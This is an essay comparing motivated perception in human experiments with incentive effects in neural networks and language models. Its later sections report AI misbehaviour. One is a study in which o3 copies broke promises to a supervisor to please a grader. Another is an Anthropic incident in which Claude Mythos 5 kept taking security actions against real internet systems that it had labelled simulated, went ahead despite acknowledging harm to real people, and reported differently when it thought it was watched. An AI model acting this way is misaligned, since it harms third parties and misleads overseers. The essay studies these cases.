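The results of Hoffman and of Berke and colleagues are then special cases. With one task, a system can merge any states that have the same payoff. Each new task can only add to the distinctions worth keeping. A system without enough capacity for all of them does best to drop those that add least to its overall payoff, so it may still drop distinctions that only a rare task needs. The fully optimal encoding is accurate only about differences that affect the payoff in at least some of the tasks.

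### Networks that solve many tasks at once

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* that, under certain conditions, a classifier that solves enough tasks must represent the underlying variables themselves, even if those variables are never training targets.

Each input in their set-up comes from a hidden point with $D$ coordinates. The network never sees the point directly. It receives a series of noisy measurements, scrambled by a fixed non-linear function, and has to answer several yes/no questions at the same time. Each question asks on which side of some boundary the point lies, and the boundaries are straight lines or flat surfaces in the hidden space. The theorem has these conditions:

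- The network gives the correct probability for every answer.
- There are at least as many tasks as hidden coordinates, and the boundaries face in enough different directions to cover all $D$ dimensions.
- The measurements contain some noise.

The network's internal state must then contain the best available estimate of the hidden point. With the usual S-shaped output function, a linear decoder can read out this estimate, at least approximately. If the boundaries are random and there are many more tasks than coordinates, the network also represents the coordinates along perpendicular directions. Vafidis and colleagues call such a representation disentangled.

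The proof works because a probability reveals a distance. If the noise that remains after averaging $t$ measurements has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$, and $\hat{Y}$ is the probability of a "yes", the estimated point lies at a distance of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat{Y})$$

from the boundary, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose there are two coordinates, one task asks whether the first is positive, and the other asks whether the second is. If the remaining noise is 0.1 and the network answers 0.84 and 0.31, the distances are 0.1 and −0.05, so its estimate of the point is (0.1, −0.05). Without noise, the answers would be 1 and 0, which reveal only the quadrant. Ambiguous inputs are therefore useful in training, because a network has to represent how far an input is from a boundary to give the right probability for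 it.

The experiments used recurrent networks, which update an internal state after each measurement, and GPT-2-style transformers. To test a representation, the researchers froze the network, fitted a linear decoder to points from three quadrants and used it to locate points in the fourth. With two hidden coordinates, the decoder for the recurrent networks explained 96% of the variance in the fourth quadrant, compared with 97% when it was fitted to points from all four.

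Decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than coordinates and improved once the numbers were equal. The transformers were then almost perfect, while recurrent networks with many coordinates improved more gradually and needed extra tasks before the directions were at right angles. The number of tasks needed therefore grew only in proportion to the number of coordinates. More noise in training also improved generalisation. Networks trained on three tasks with extra noise did as well as networks trained on 12 tasks with less, although the noise lowered their training accuracy.

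The theorem assumes exactly correct probabilities, which few real networks give, although Vafidis and colleagues show that independent errors tend to cancel out as tasks are added. It also covers only the variables that the tasks depend on, so it can't be used to predict whether a network will keep other properties of the input.

### Which unrewarded distinctions survive

Dalla Riva's formula gives no penalty for losing a distinction that no task uses, or for keeping it if there is room. Whether a system keeps it then depends on capacity and on how the information reaches the network. In the examples of the merged lock states and the two-colour agents, capacity was strictly limited, so the systems had to drop useless distinctions. Hermann and Lampinen's networks had no such limit and kept some information about useless single inputs, but they computed the XOR only if they used it. A distinction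 that is already plain in the input may survive even if no task uses it, while one that takes several steps to compute probably won't develop unless some task rewards it.

Training on a wider mix of tasks or examples can reward a system for keeping a distinction. Placing coins at random did this for the CoinRun agent, because the coin's position then affected which action earned a reward.

This predicts that a classifier with a single goal may confuse different kinds of ambiguity. The mushroom with conflicting cues had log-odds of −0.85, the sum of its cap (−2) and gills (+1.15). A blurred photograph in which the cap contributes −0.85 and the gills nothing gives the same probability of poison. An app trained only to estimate that probability isn't rewarded for keeping the two cases apart. A sharper photograph might settle the second case but would not help with the first, so an app that had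 merged them couldn't tell its user whether to take another picture.

A second task could preserve the difference if it weights the cues differently. Training the network to name the shape of the cap as well would favor representing the cap separately from the gills. Training it to predict whether the mushroom is poisonous to dogs would add almost nothing if the same cues mattered in the same proportions. None of these studies tested conflicting cues like these, but a study could do so by training two networks on the same photographs, each with a different second task, and fitting probes for the cap and the gills.

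## Do people see what they want to see?

A hungry walker who hopes that a mushroom is edible may call it edible on little evidence. If motivated perception is real, the mushroom may also look different to the walker, with darker gills, for example. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1940s, when one experiment found that poorer children overestimated the size of coins more than richer children did. Critics replied that the poorer children might have been less familiar with the coins or misremembered them, and by the end of the 1950s the subject had gone out of fashion. Balcetis and Dunning (2006) returned to it in *See What You Want to See*, with five experiments on drawings that people can see in two ways.

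### A horse, a seal and a bag of beans

In one of the experiments, students played a computer game that would supposedly decide whether they ate sweets or partly liquefied canned beans. For half of the students, farm animals on the screen earned points and sea creatures lost them, and for the other half it was the reverse. The researchers had rigged the game so that students needed a horse (or, for the other half, a seal) in the last round to avoid the beans. The last picture, which later researchers often call the seal-donkey figure, was a drawing that people can see as either the head of a horse or a whole seal.

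A control group followed the same game as proofreaders, knowing that they wouldn't have to eat anything.

| Group | Reported a horse | Reported a seal |
|---|---|---|
| Hoping for a horse | 67% | 33% |
| Hoping for a seal | 27% | 73% |
| Control, horse worth most | 65% | 35% |
| Control, seal worth most | 70% | 30% |

The control group makes it unlikely that students simply expected a good animal after a run of bad ones. It also suggests that the effect came almost entirely from students hoping for a seal, since those hoping for a horse answered much as the proofreaders did.

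Another experiment used a figure that could be a B or a 13. For some students, a letter would earn them orange juice and a number a foul-smelling vegetable drink. The rule was reversed for the others. The figure appeared for 0.4 seconds before a staged computer crash. Of the 50 students who said they had seen a character, 82% named the one that would get them the juice.

The students could have been lying, so Balcetis and Dunning ran several checks. When they showed 28 other students a clear B or a clear 13, all of them reported it truthfully. However, it takes more nerve to lie about a clear figure than to misreport an ambiguous one.

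In a third experiment, a hidden camera recorded where students first looked when the labels "farm animal" and "sea creature" appeared on the screen. Of those hoping for a farm animal, 63% looked first at that label and 14% at the other. Of those hoping for a sea creature, 42% looked first at the sea creature label and 31% at the farm animal label. But the labels appeared half a second after the drawing disappeared, so students had time to choose an answer before looking at its label.

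A word-recognition test gave results that are hard to interpret. After seeing the drawing, students hoping for a horse recognised farm words such as "saddle" 318 milliseconds faster than sea words such as "blubber", while students hoping for a seal recognised sea words 105 milliseconds faster. Among students who took the word test before seeing the drawing, the corresponding differences were 73 and 85 milliseconds, so the drawing made a large difference only for those hoping for a horse. About three quarters of the students hoping for a seal in this experiment reported seeing a horse, so their faster recognition of sea words can't simply reflect what they had seen.

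The last experiment is the best evidence against lying. After the drawing and the fake crash, the experimenter claimed to have mixed up the rule, so that the other kind of animal now led to the orange juice. A student who had seen both animals and wanted the juice should have switched answers. But all 13 students who had first hoped for a farm animal reported a horse, which now meant the vegetable drink. Of the 14 who had first hoped for a sea creature, four reported a seal, eight a horse and two nothing at all. Deliberate lying doesn't explain this pattern well. However, most people see a horse without any encouragement, so only the four students who reported a seal are evidence that a wish changed anything here.

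### A head start or a faster rate

In most of these experiments, participants' answers decided their reward, so they always had a reason to misreport what they saw. A team based at Stanford University removed that reason in a brain-imaging experiment in 2019. Thirty people looked at images that blended a face with a scene, and earned 10 cents for correctly saying which was stronger. Before each image, a supposed teammate bet on "face" or "scene". The participant won 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong. The bet's outcome depended only on the image, so a false answer couldn't change it and could only lose the participant the 10 cents.

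Participants still leaned towards the category they were hoping for, and those with the strongest bias earned the least. In other rounds, an opponent made the bets, and participants lost money when the opponent was right. In those rounds they leaned away from the category the opponent had bet on, so merely reading the word "face" can't have caused the bias.

To find out what kind of bias this was, the team fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as noisy evidence building up over time. The evidence $x$ begins at a starting point $z$, somewhere between 0 and $a$. In each short interval $\Delta t$ it changes by

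$$\Delta x = v\,\Delta t + \text{noise}$$

until it reaches $a$, when the person answers "face", or 0, when the person answers "scene". The drift rate $v$ is positive if the image seems to contain more face and negative if it seems to contain more scene. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability of answering "face" is

$$P(\text{face}) = \frac{1-e^{-2vz}}{1-e^{-2va}}$$

or simply $z/a$ when $v$ is zero.

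Suppose an image is exactly half face and half scene, and $a$ is 2. An unbiased person starts at 1 with no drift and answers "face" half the time. A wish to see a face could raise that share to 60% either by moving the starting point to 1.2 or by raising the drift rate to 0.2. The criterion $c$ of signal detection theory can't separate these two cases because it depends only on the answers, but response times can.

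| Bias | "Face", all answers | "Face", answers at a fifth of the average time | "Face", answers at the average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 83% | 52% |
| Drift rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A bias in the starting point affects quick decisions most, because little noise has accumulated to obscure it. A bias in the drift rate keeps adding to the evidence until the decision is made.

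Biases in starting point and drift rate can run in opposite directions. Mulder, Prummer and colleagues (2023), in *Drift–diffusion modeling reveals that masked faces are preconceived as unfriendly*, asked 136 people whether ambiguous faces, with and without a medical mask, looked friendly. Masks biased the answers slightly towards "friendly". In the fitted model, masks moved the starting point closer to "unfriendly" but shifted the drift rate towards "friendly".

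Researchers commonly treat a shift in the starting point as a response bias, because it exists before the image appears, and a shift in the drift rate as a change in perception. In the Stanford experiment, the best-fitting model included both shifts, with somewhat stronger evidence for the drift bias. A follow-up with 38 people, *Pupil-linked arousal biases evidence accumulation towards desirable percepts during perceptual decision-making*, again found a bias towards the category people wanted to see, even though they were paid for accuracy.

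The brain images gave the drift bias some independent support. The team trained a classifier to tell from activity in visual areas whether a person was looking at a clear face or a clear scene, then applied it to the blended images. When participants hoped for a scene, the activity looked slightly more like a response to a scene. The average effect was barely statistically significant, but it was much larger in people whose answers were more biased (correlation 0.69). The size of the effect was also associated with each person's drift bias, but not with their starting point. The starting-point bias was instead associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, and this activity rose before the image appeared.

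### Percepts, judgements and helpful participants

Firestone and Scholl (2015) argue in *Cognition does not affect perception* that none of the hundreds of reported effects provides compelling evidence that desires or beliefs change what people see. One of their main objections is demand effects, in which participants guess an experiment's purpose and adjust their answers to suit it. In a well-known example, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper. The effect disappeared when other researchers told participants that the backpack held monitoring equipment, and only participants who had guessed the hypothesis showed it.

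Demand effects have less force as an objection to the horse and seal experiment, because Balcetis and Dunning questioned their students afterwards and excluded the few who had worked out its purpose. They could more easily explain the Stanford result, since the bets made the manipulation obvious, but participants would then have been giving up money to please the experimenters.

A sincere answer may also report what a person judged rather than what they saw. In one study that Firestone and Scholl describe, people threw a ball at a target and then estimated how far away the target was. Throwing a heavy ball raised the estimate when the researchers asked how far away the target felt, all things considered, but not when they asked how far away it looked. The students who saw a horse-like seal for one second might likewise have formed an honest belief about an unclear picture without the picture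 looking any different to them.

A change in drift rate doesn't prove that perception changed, because the drift rate can also change for reasons unrelated to perception. If a preference for one answer grows stronger during a trial, it adds to the evidence at every moment, just as a perceptual bias would. The Stanford team acknowledged this, and it was part of their reason for also measuring brain activity. Rewards also change drift rates in tasks where people only have to choose a movement. *Pupil-linked phasic arousal predicts a reduction of choice bias across species* reports biases in the build-up of evidence for decisions based on memory, where there is no picture to misperceive.

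### Paying for one answer while tracking the eyes

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, tried to measure perception without asking people to report what they saw. People's eyes follow a moving object smoothly, at a speed that depends on how fast the object seems to move. The eyes should therefore speed up if a reward makes a dot look faster, but not if it changes only what people report.

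Twenty people watched two dots cross a screen one after the other and said which had moved faster. One dot always moved at 8 degrees of visual angle per second, and the other at between 4 and 12. In the first block of trials, neither answer earned a special reward. In the second block, half of the participants received 10 cents for correctly choosing the first dot and 1 cent for correctly choosing the second, and the rewards were reversed for the other half.

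Wolf and colleagues calculated how far the reward shifted the speed at which the two dots counted as equal, using the answers and the eye movements separately. The average shift was 1.75 in the answers, which was clearly different from zero, and 0.04 in the eye movements, which was indistinguishable from zero. The two shifts also clearly differed from each other. The researchers conclude that the reward changed what people said and not how fast the dots looked.

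The payments make this a weaker test of wishful seeing than the Stanford experiment. Participants who were unsure could expect to earn more by answering "first" even when they thought "second" was more likely, although Wolf and colleagues write that accurate answers earned the most. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the first dot was faster can expect 3 cents for answering "first" and 0.7 cents for answering "second". The best policy is to answer "first" whenever its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%, the same rule as in the mushroom app. A strong response bias was therefore the sensible reaction to the payments. The Stanford team had already suggested that similar payments explained why earlier studies found biased answers but no change in perception, and they had designed their bets to avoid this problem.

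The average shift in eye movements, 0.04, is also an imprecise estimate. With 20 people and a standard deviation of 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, so the eyes could have shifted about half as much as the answers did. In a pilot with two people, the difference between answers and eyes was so large that three participants seemed enough for the main study. Wolf and colleagues tested 20 to be safe, but the standardised difference was about a tenth as large as in the pilot.

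### Looking where the points are

A separate experiment with 60 people tested whether a reward improves sensitivity. Participants moved their eyes across the screen towards a disc, which split into an upper and a lower disc while their eyes were moving. Each disc contained visual noise and, half the time, a faint digit. After about 0.3 seconds the noise and digits disappeared, and participants had to say whether one of the discs had contained a digit. Correctly reporting a digit earned points equal to the digit's value, a correct "absent" earned 5, and a mistake lost 5. One location mostly had high digits and the other mostly low ones, and participants knew which was which.

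Sensitivity ($d'$) averaged 0.63 at the high-value location and 0.45 at the other, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants' eyes also landed slightly closer to the high-value disc, by 0.3 degrees on average, and the closer their eyes landed to a disc, the better they did there. Once Wolf and colleagues adjusted for where the eyes landed, the difference in sensitivity vanished. They also tested attention separately, with participants keeping their eyes still, and found no difference between the locations.

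This fits the idea that rewards improve vision by directing the eyes, although the effect was small to begin with. Participants were also more willing to report a digit at the high-value location. The researchers note that this could be either a perceptual or a response bias, but the point values alone would justify some of it. For a digit worth 7 points, the best policy is to answer "present" when its probability is above 45%, and for a digit worth 3 points the threshold is 56%.

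### Gaze and ambiguous figures

The same explanation might apply to the drawing of the horse and the seal. The drawing stayed on the screen for one second, long enough for several eye movements, and the blended images in the Stanford experiment stayed for four seconds. If people who want to see a face look at the eyes, and people who want to see a scene look elsewhere, they receive different evidence from the same image.

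Wolf and colleagues first let 16 people look freely at four ambiguous drawings, including the horse-seal and the B-13, and at blends of faces and houses. Participants pressed a button whenever the image seemed to switch readings. Their gaze began to differ around 0.3 seconds before the press for most of the images, but less than 0.1 seconds before it for the B-13. However, pressing a button takes a few tenths of a second, so the reading may have changed before the gaze did.

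The same people looked at different parts of the image depending on which interpretation the researchers asked them to see, though the researchers didn't mention eye movements. For the horse-seal drawing, which was about 19 degrees wide, where they looked differed by an average of 6 degrees.

The final experiment is better evidence about cause, because the researchers controlled where people looked. Twenty-four people fixed their gaze on one of two spots, each chosen to favour a different reading. The image then appeared for about 0.3 seconds, or until their gaze moved away. Across the four drawings, people tended to report the reading that their spot favoured. A blend of a face and a house seemed balanced at 43% face when they looked between the eyes, and at 49% when they looked at a prominent part of the house.

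The effect was significant for the B-13, the duck-rabbit and a drawing of a young or old woman, but not for the horse-seal ($p = 0.107$), which Balcetis and Dunning used in four of their five experiments. Each person saw each drawing only ten times, so the test may have been too weak to detect a real effect. Still, the gaze explanation has the least support for the figure used in most of those experiments.

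Another gap in the argument is that its two links come from different tasks. The digit experiment indicates that rewards can attract the gaze to a location, and the forced-gaze experiment indicates that gaze can change how people interpret an image. Neither of the experiments with ambiguous images involved a reward, and no participant in the digit or forced-gaze experiment was hoping to see a seal.

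### What each side can still say

Defenders of motivated perception can question whether smooth eye movements are a fair measure of what people see. In the block without special rewards, eye movements agreed closely with participants' answers (a correlation of 0.95), and earlier work found that the eyes follow perceived motion more than the motion of the image on the retina. But people's eyes sometimes track motion that they don't consciously see. Wolf and colleagues also measured eye speed only between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds after each dot began to move, so they would have missed any later effect of reward on perception. A dot's speed can be hard to judge, but it doesn't have two competing readings as the horse-seal does, and wishes might matter only when there are two.

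The Stanford brain images are also still unexplained. Wolf and colleagues suggest that gaze and responses could have produced such results, since both affect the brain areas involved. Consistent with this, the frontal eye fields, which help control gaze and attention, were more active when participants chose the category they were hoping for. The Stanford team thought this meant attention might partly explain the bias. If gaze or attention was responsible, activity in visual areas would have changed because people selected different evidence from the image, rather than because the brain interpreted the same evidence more favourably.

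According to Firestone and Scholl, people who see what they want because they look in the right place are not showing motivated perception. Moving the eyes changes the input to vision, just as closing them does, and the effect is the same whatever the reason for moving them. They criticise the horse-seal and B-13 experiments for not measuring attention, which can select parts of an image even when the eyes are still.

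Balcetis and Dunning could reply that they had already proposed this mechanism. They suggested that a person hoping for a seal might search the drawing for features of a seal, or might accept a weaker match. Their main point is that the wish determines how the person interprets the drawing before they are aware of any alternative. If the search succeeds, the person actually sees a seal rather than just claiming to. The two sides could therefore agree on every step from the wish to the eye movement to seeing the seal, and still disagree about whether to call it an effect on perception.

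The second mechanism differs from the first because it would work even if the eyes didn't move. An experiment could test this by combining the Stanford bets with the forced-gaze method, so that people hope to see a face or a house while looking at a fixed spot. If the bias in their answers disappeared, gaze would be enough to explain it. If the bias remained, the researchers would still have to determine whether people were interpreting the image favourably, shifting their attention or giving biased answers, though an image shown for only 0.3 seconds leaves little time for attention to shift.

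## How far the comparison with human motivated perception holds

A network trained with extra weight on dogs may call an unclear photograph a dog, and a student who hopes to avoid drinking liquefied beans may call an unclear drawing a seal. In both cases an incentive seems to have biased the answer. But the incentives act at different times and on different things, so each case is only limited evidence about the other.

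### When the payoff acts

In the Stanford experiment with faces and scenes, the students had a wish about each image while they looked at it. The bet changed from image to image, and their answers changed with it. A classifier's loss acts earlier, during training, and the finished program contains the weights but not the loss. If the makers of the mushroom app decided today that false alarms were worse than misses, the app would keep giving the same labels until someone retrained it or moved its threshold. The app resembles a mushroom picker who learned in a region full of poisonous species and still distrusts pale gills after moving somewhere safer.

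Language models are a partial exception, because a user can describe rewards and penalties in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues changed models' answers by stating the penalty for errors. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried a wider range of stakes on five models, all now old. They put a sentence before a task, such as a promise of 1,000 dollars for success or a warning that effort would make no real difference. The promise raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose that task over another. The warning had the opposite effects and also lowered the quality of their work, while encouraging sentences had mixed effects on quality.

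A model could behave this way without wanting anything, since human writing contains plenty of evidence that people put less effort into pointless work. Nahum and colleagues also measured only behaviour, so their results can't show whether a stake changes how a model encodes an input.

### What there is to gain

Molnar and Loewenstein's *Thoughts and Players* describes a view in which beliefs about one's own worth or prospects are themselves a source of pleasure or pain, whereas economists usually treat beliefs only as an input to decisions. So if seeing a seal means getting orange juice, a person can gain from seeing one before the juice arrives. A classifier gains nothing from its answer; training only makes answers with a lower loss more likely.

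The difference also shows up in the payments. Let $a$ be the answer and $s$ what the image really shows. A payoff can have two parts,

$$R(a,s) + W(s)$$

where $R$ depends on the answer and $W$ depends only on the image. Wanting the image to show a face means having a $W$ that is higher for faces. The Stanford bets were payments of this kind, whereas Wolf and colleagues paid more for one correct answer than for the other, which changes $R$. The table applies both kinds of payment to an image with a 40% chance of being mostly face.

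| Payment | Average for "face" | Average for "scene" | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents for a correct answer, plus a 40-cent bet on "face" | −4 cents | −2 cents | scene |
| 10 cents for a correct "face", 1 cent for a correct "scene" | 4 cents | 0.6 cents | face |

In the first row, the bet loses 8 cents on average whatever the person answers, so a lean towards "face" can only cost money, but people still leaned that way.

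Would training on such bets give a classifier the same lean? Suppose it gives answer $a$ to image $x$ with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$, and training changes the weights in whatever direction raises the average payoff. The contribution of $W$ to that direction is

$$\sum_a W(s)\,\nabla \pi(a\mid x) = W(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a\mid x) = 0$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. It is zero because the probabilities of the answers always add up to 1. In practice $W$ would add some random noise to training, but no systematic lean.

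Class weights, penalties for misses and rewards for abstaining all change $R$. They can make favouring one label the best policy, so a trained system's tendency to favour that label isn't evidence of anything like a wish.

The comparison is harder to assess for an agent. Suppose an agent earns a reward for finishing a task but should stop if the system it is working on is real rather than simulated. If it judges the system to be simulated, it can continue and earn the reward. The judgement therefore affects its reward, even though it isn't rewarded for the judgement itself.

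### Choosing the evidence and reading the encoding

People also choose their evidence by moving their eyes, whereas an ordinary image classifier receives one fixed image. The classifier may give some parts of the image more weight than others, but it can't collect more evidence. An agent moving through a maze changes what it sees next with each step, and a language model with software tools selects which checks to run and when to stop. The gaze explanation for the human results therefore has a counterpart in agents, but not in ordinary image classifiers.

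Researchers can examine the encoding much more directly in machines than in people. They can read a network's inner layers, overwrite them, or hold them fixed while retraining the rest, as Schaffner and colleagues did with their encoder. The Stanford team had to infer the encoding from brain scans. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's beliefs as internal representations that emerge in response to an input. Under that definition, researchers can try to measure a belief separately from the model's answer, though the probes are imperfect.

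### Slow learning from rewards

The comparison holds best for learning over many rewarded trials. Schaffner and colleagues found that two kinds of payment affected the precision of people and small networks in similar ways. Differences in timing and stake don't weaken the comparison here, because the rewards had already shaped both the people and the networks, and the effect didn't depend on wanting a particular result at the moment of looking. However, the similarity is limited to precision and doesn't extend to wishful seeing.

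Slow learning can also teach a language model to respond to payoffs when it is later used. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using four saved stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. What developers intend usually coincides with what the model expects its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, to reward, so the researchers had to separate the two to find out which one the model was following.

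They did so by fine-tuning copies of the model on invented news articles, textbooks and similar documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

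| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's responses favoured the grader much more strongly late in training. The researchers also used harmless conflicts, such as single versus double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 tests, the lean towards the grader grew during training, while responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

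Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

These results weaken the objection about timing. A model receives no reward while it is in use, but it can still have a belief about what earns reward, and that belief can affect what it does. The experiment doesn't show motivated perception, though, because the copies had different weights and a model can break a promise without misreading anything.

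### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a closer case. Several Claude models were working on security exercises and had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, they could reach the real internet, which left them to classify each network reply as coming from a real system or a simulated one.

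Anthropic compared how two of the models classified this evidence in their written reasoning during the task with how separate copies classified it one piece at a time.

| Model | Judged real when shown alone | Judged real during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% |

The figures for the research model cover only a period in which it was deliberating about whether it was in a simulation. It ran tests and found mixed evidence, including genuine security certificates and some replies that seemed too fast for a real network. When Anthropic replayed that period, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in one.

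The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the separate copies had to answer the question, while Mythos 5 didn't mention it for 27% of its actions. But Mythos 5 called the evidence simulated for 72% of its actions, so a large gap remains even after excluding the 27%.

Some of that gap could be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the reply makes the chance that the system is real 80%. If the instructions had made a simulation 99 times as likely as a real system, the chance is only about 4%. But four such replies, if independent, would raise it to 72%, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. The best defence of its judgement would be that the replies weren't independent, since one very elaborate simulation could produce them all.

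Training may also have given models a strong expectation that they are in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion whenever they are uncertain, because many training environments are simulations. A classifier trained mostly on images of cats leans towards "cat" for the same reason, without any wish to see one.

Other results look more like the effect of a motive. When the researchers paused the record at different points and asked Mythos 5 about possible real effects, it acknowledged them in up to about 88% of its answers soon after it had settled on a plan. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%, even though evidence had been accumulating. It also acknowledged possible harm more often in a note described as private (27% compared with 13%). That difference suggests a response bias, because only the supposed reader changed.

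Every time the researchers asked, the research model generated an answer acknowledging at least some bias. I give these answers less weight because, when the researchers asked the question in the published example, they had already accused the model of explaining away unwelcome results.

If the models had misperceived their situation and acted on the mistake, correcting it should have changed their actions. For Mythos 5 it often didn't. At one point, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the next step in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from taking that step. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same separation between what the model said and what it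 did in a different case at the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 often went ahead even when, asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

Momentum may explain part of this. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it.

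Anthropic also looked for a mismatch between the model's words and its internal activity. One tool, which translates that activity into sentences, showed signs of "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated. This would suggest that the internal activity was sometimes more accurate than the model's words. But the tool's translations can contain false details, and Anthropic considers the evidence weak.

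### Whether training caused the bias

Anthropic found no single cause in training. An automatic check flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% near the end. If the rewards had been strengthening the habit, the rate should have risen. However, most of the flagged cases involved behavior such as exploiting a loophole in the rules, and it is unclear how closely they relate to mistaking the internet for a simulation.

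The best causal evidence comes from comparing two versions of Mythos 5 that continued from the same point in training. One had more training tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In some such tasks, success is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Across 60 simulated test runs per version, the average score for biased reasoning (1 is best, 10 is worst) fell from 5.2 at the starting point to 2.8 in the version with more of these tasks and to 4.1 in the final Mythos 5.

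So the mix of training tasks can reduce the bias, but this doesn't establish that rewards caused it. The versions may also have differed in another way, since the final Mythos 5 had a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that writes out its reasoning can also learn to argue for whichever conclusion training rewarded, in which case its stated reasons are a poor guide to how it reached its answer.

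### Repeating the human experiments

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political studies, which originally had 8,558 participants, on ten language models. Motivated reasoning concerns how people weigh arguments, so it is related to motivated perception but distinct from it. In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position.

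The researchers compared the average answers of models and people across the conditions of each study, using a correlation that is 1 if both sets of averages rank the conditions in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. No model had a strong positive correlation with people in any study. GPT-4o mini came closest, with 0.53 in the energy law study, but scored −0.26 in a study about oil drilling and immigration. Models also declined to answer so often that only three of the ten gave enough responses for all four studies.

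Earlier studies found humanlike motivated reasoning in models assigned a persona, such as a political affiliation. Pate and colleagues added demographic details in one of their four studies but still found no match with people.

Reminders of party loyalty unsurprisingly have little effect on a model, since it has no party. Even a close match with the human results would have been hard to interpret, because the original studies appeared between 2013 and 2016 and the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. These results therefore count against using such models as stand-ins for people in surveys, but they don't rule out that a model favours conclusions that its training rewarded.

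### A test for machine motivated perception

A stronger test would change only the stake, keep the input and weights the same, and measure the encoding as well as the answer. Anthropic came close by changing the stake for the research model without changing its weights. When new instructions let the model end the task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target. The researchers measured whether the model stopped, but not how it encoded the evidence.

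The Stanford images would suit a vision-language model whose inner layers are open to researchers. The prompt would offer a small reward for accuracy and describe a bet that the model wins or loses depending only on the image. There would be four versions, in which the model wins or loses if the image is mostly a face, or wins or loses if it is mostly a scene. A probe fitted to clear images without bets would then estimate the log-odds of "face", written $\ell$, from the model's internal activity. The effect of the wish is

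$$m = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\ell_{\text{win, face}} - \ell_{\text{lose, face}} - \ell_{\text{win, scene}} + \ell_{\text{lose, scene}}\right)$$

If the four values are 0.5, 0.1, −0.5 and −0.1, $m$ is 0.2. In this example, merely reading the word "face" also shifts the probe by 0.3, but the formula cancels that effect, as it would any effect of reading "win". Applying the same formula to the model's answers gives the lean in what it reports.

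Whether a probe can detect an effect of the bet depends on where it is placed. In the usual design, the vision encoder receives only the image, so its output can't depend on the bet. The bet can affect how the language model's layers process the image, but normally only if it comes before the image in the prompt, because each position draws only on what came before it. If the bet comes after the image, any bias it causes in the answer must arise at later positions.

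A positive $m$ alone wouldn't be enough, because the probe might detect which category the prompt makes desirable instead of how the model interprets the image. Running the probe on a blank image would measure the size of that effect. The researchers could also copy the activity at the image's positions from a run without a bet into a run with one.

| Encoding of the image | Answer | Likely explanation |
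|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Leans towards the wanted category | Response bias or a different threshold |
| Leans towards the wanted category | Unchanged | A change in encoding that doesn't affect the label |
| Leans towards the wanted category | Leans too, until the original encoding is restored | Motivated perception |

The stake would have to matter to the model. Researchers could check this by testing whether the same bet affects its choice between two tasks. The model might also recognise the bet as a test and answer accordingly. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through fine-tuning partly to avoid this problem, but fine-tuning changes the weights.

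A version of this test for agents could have the model judge whether a system is real or simulated. The model would read the same replies from the network twice, once when it could stop without penalty and once when it could not, while a probe estimated how strongly its inner layers represented the system as real. If only the written conclusion changed, the bias would be in what the model reported. If the probe moved towards "simulated" when stopping was penalized, and restoring the internal activity from the penalty-free reading also restored the original conclusion, the penalty would have changed how the model took in the evidence.
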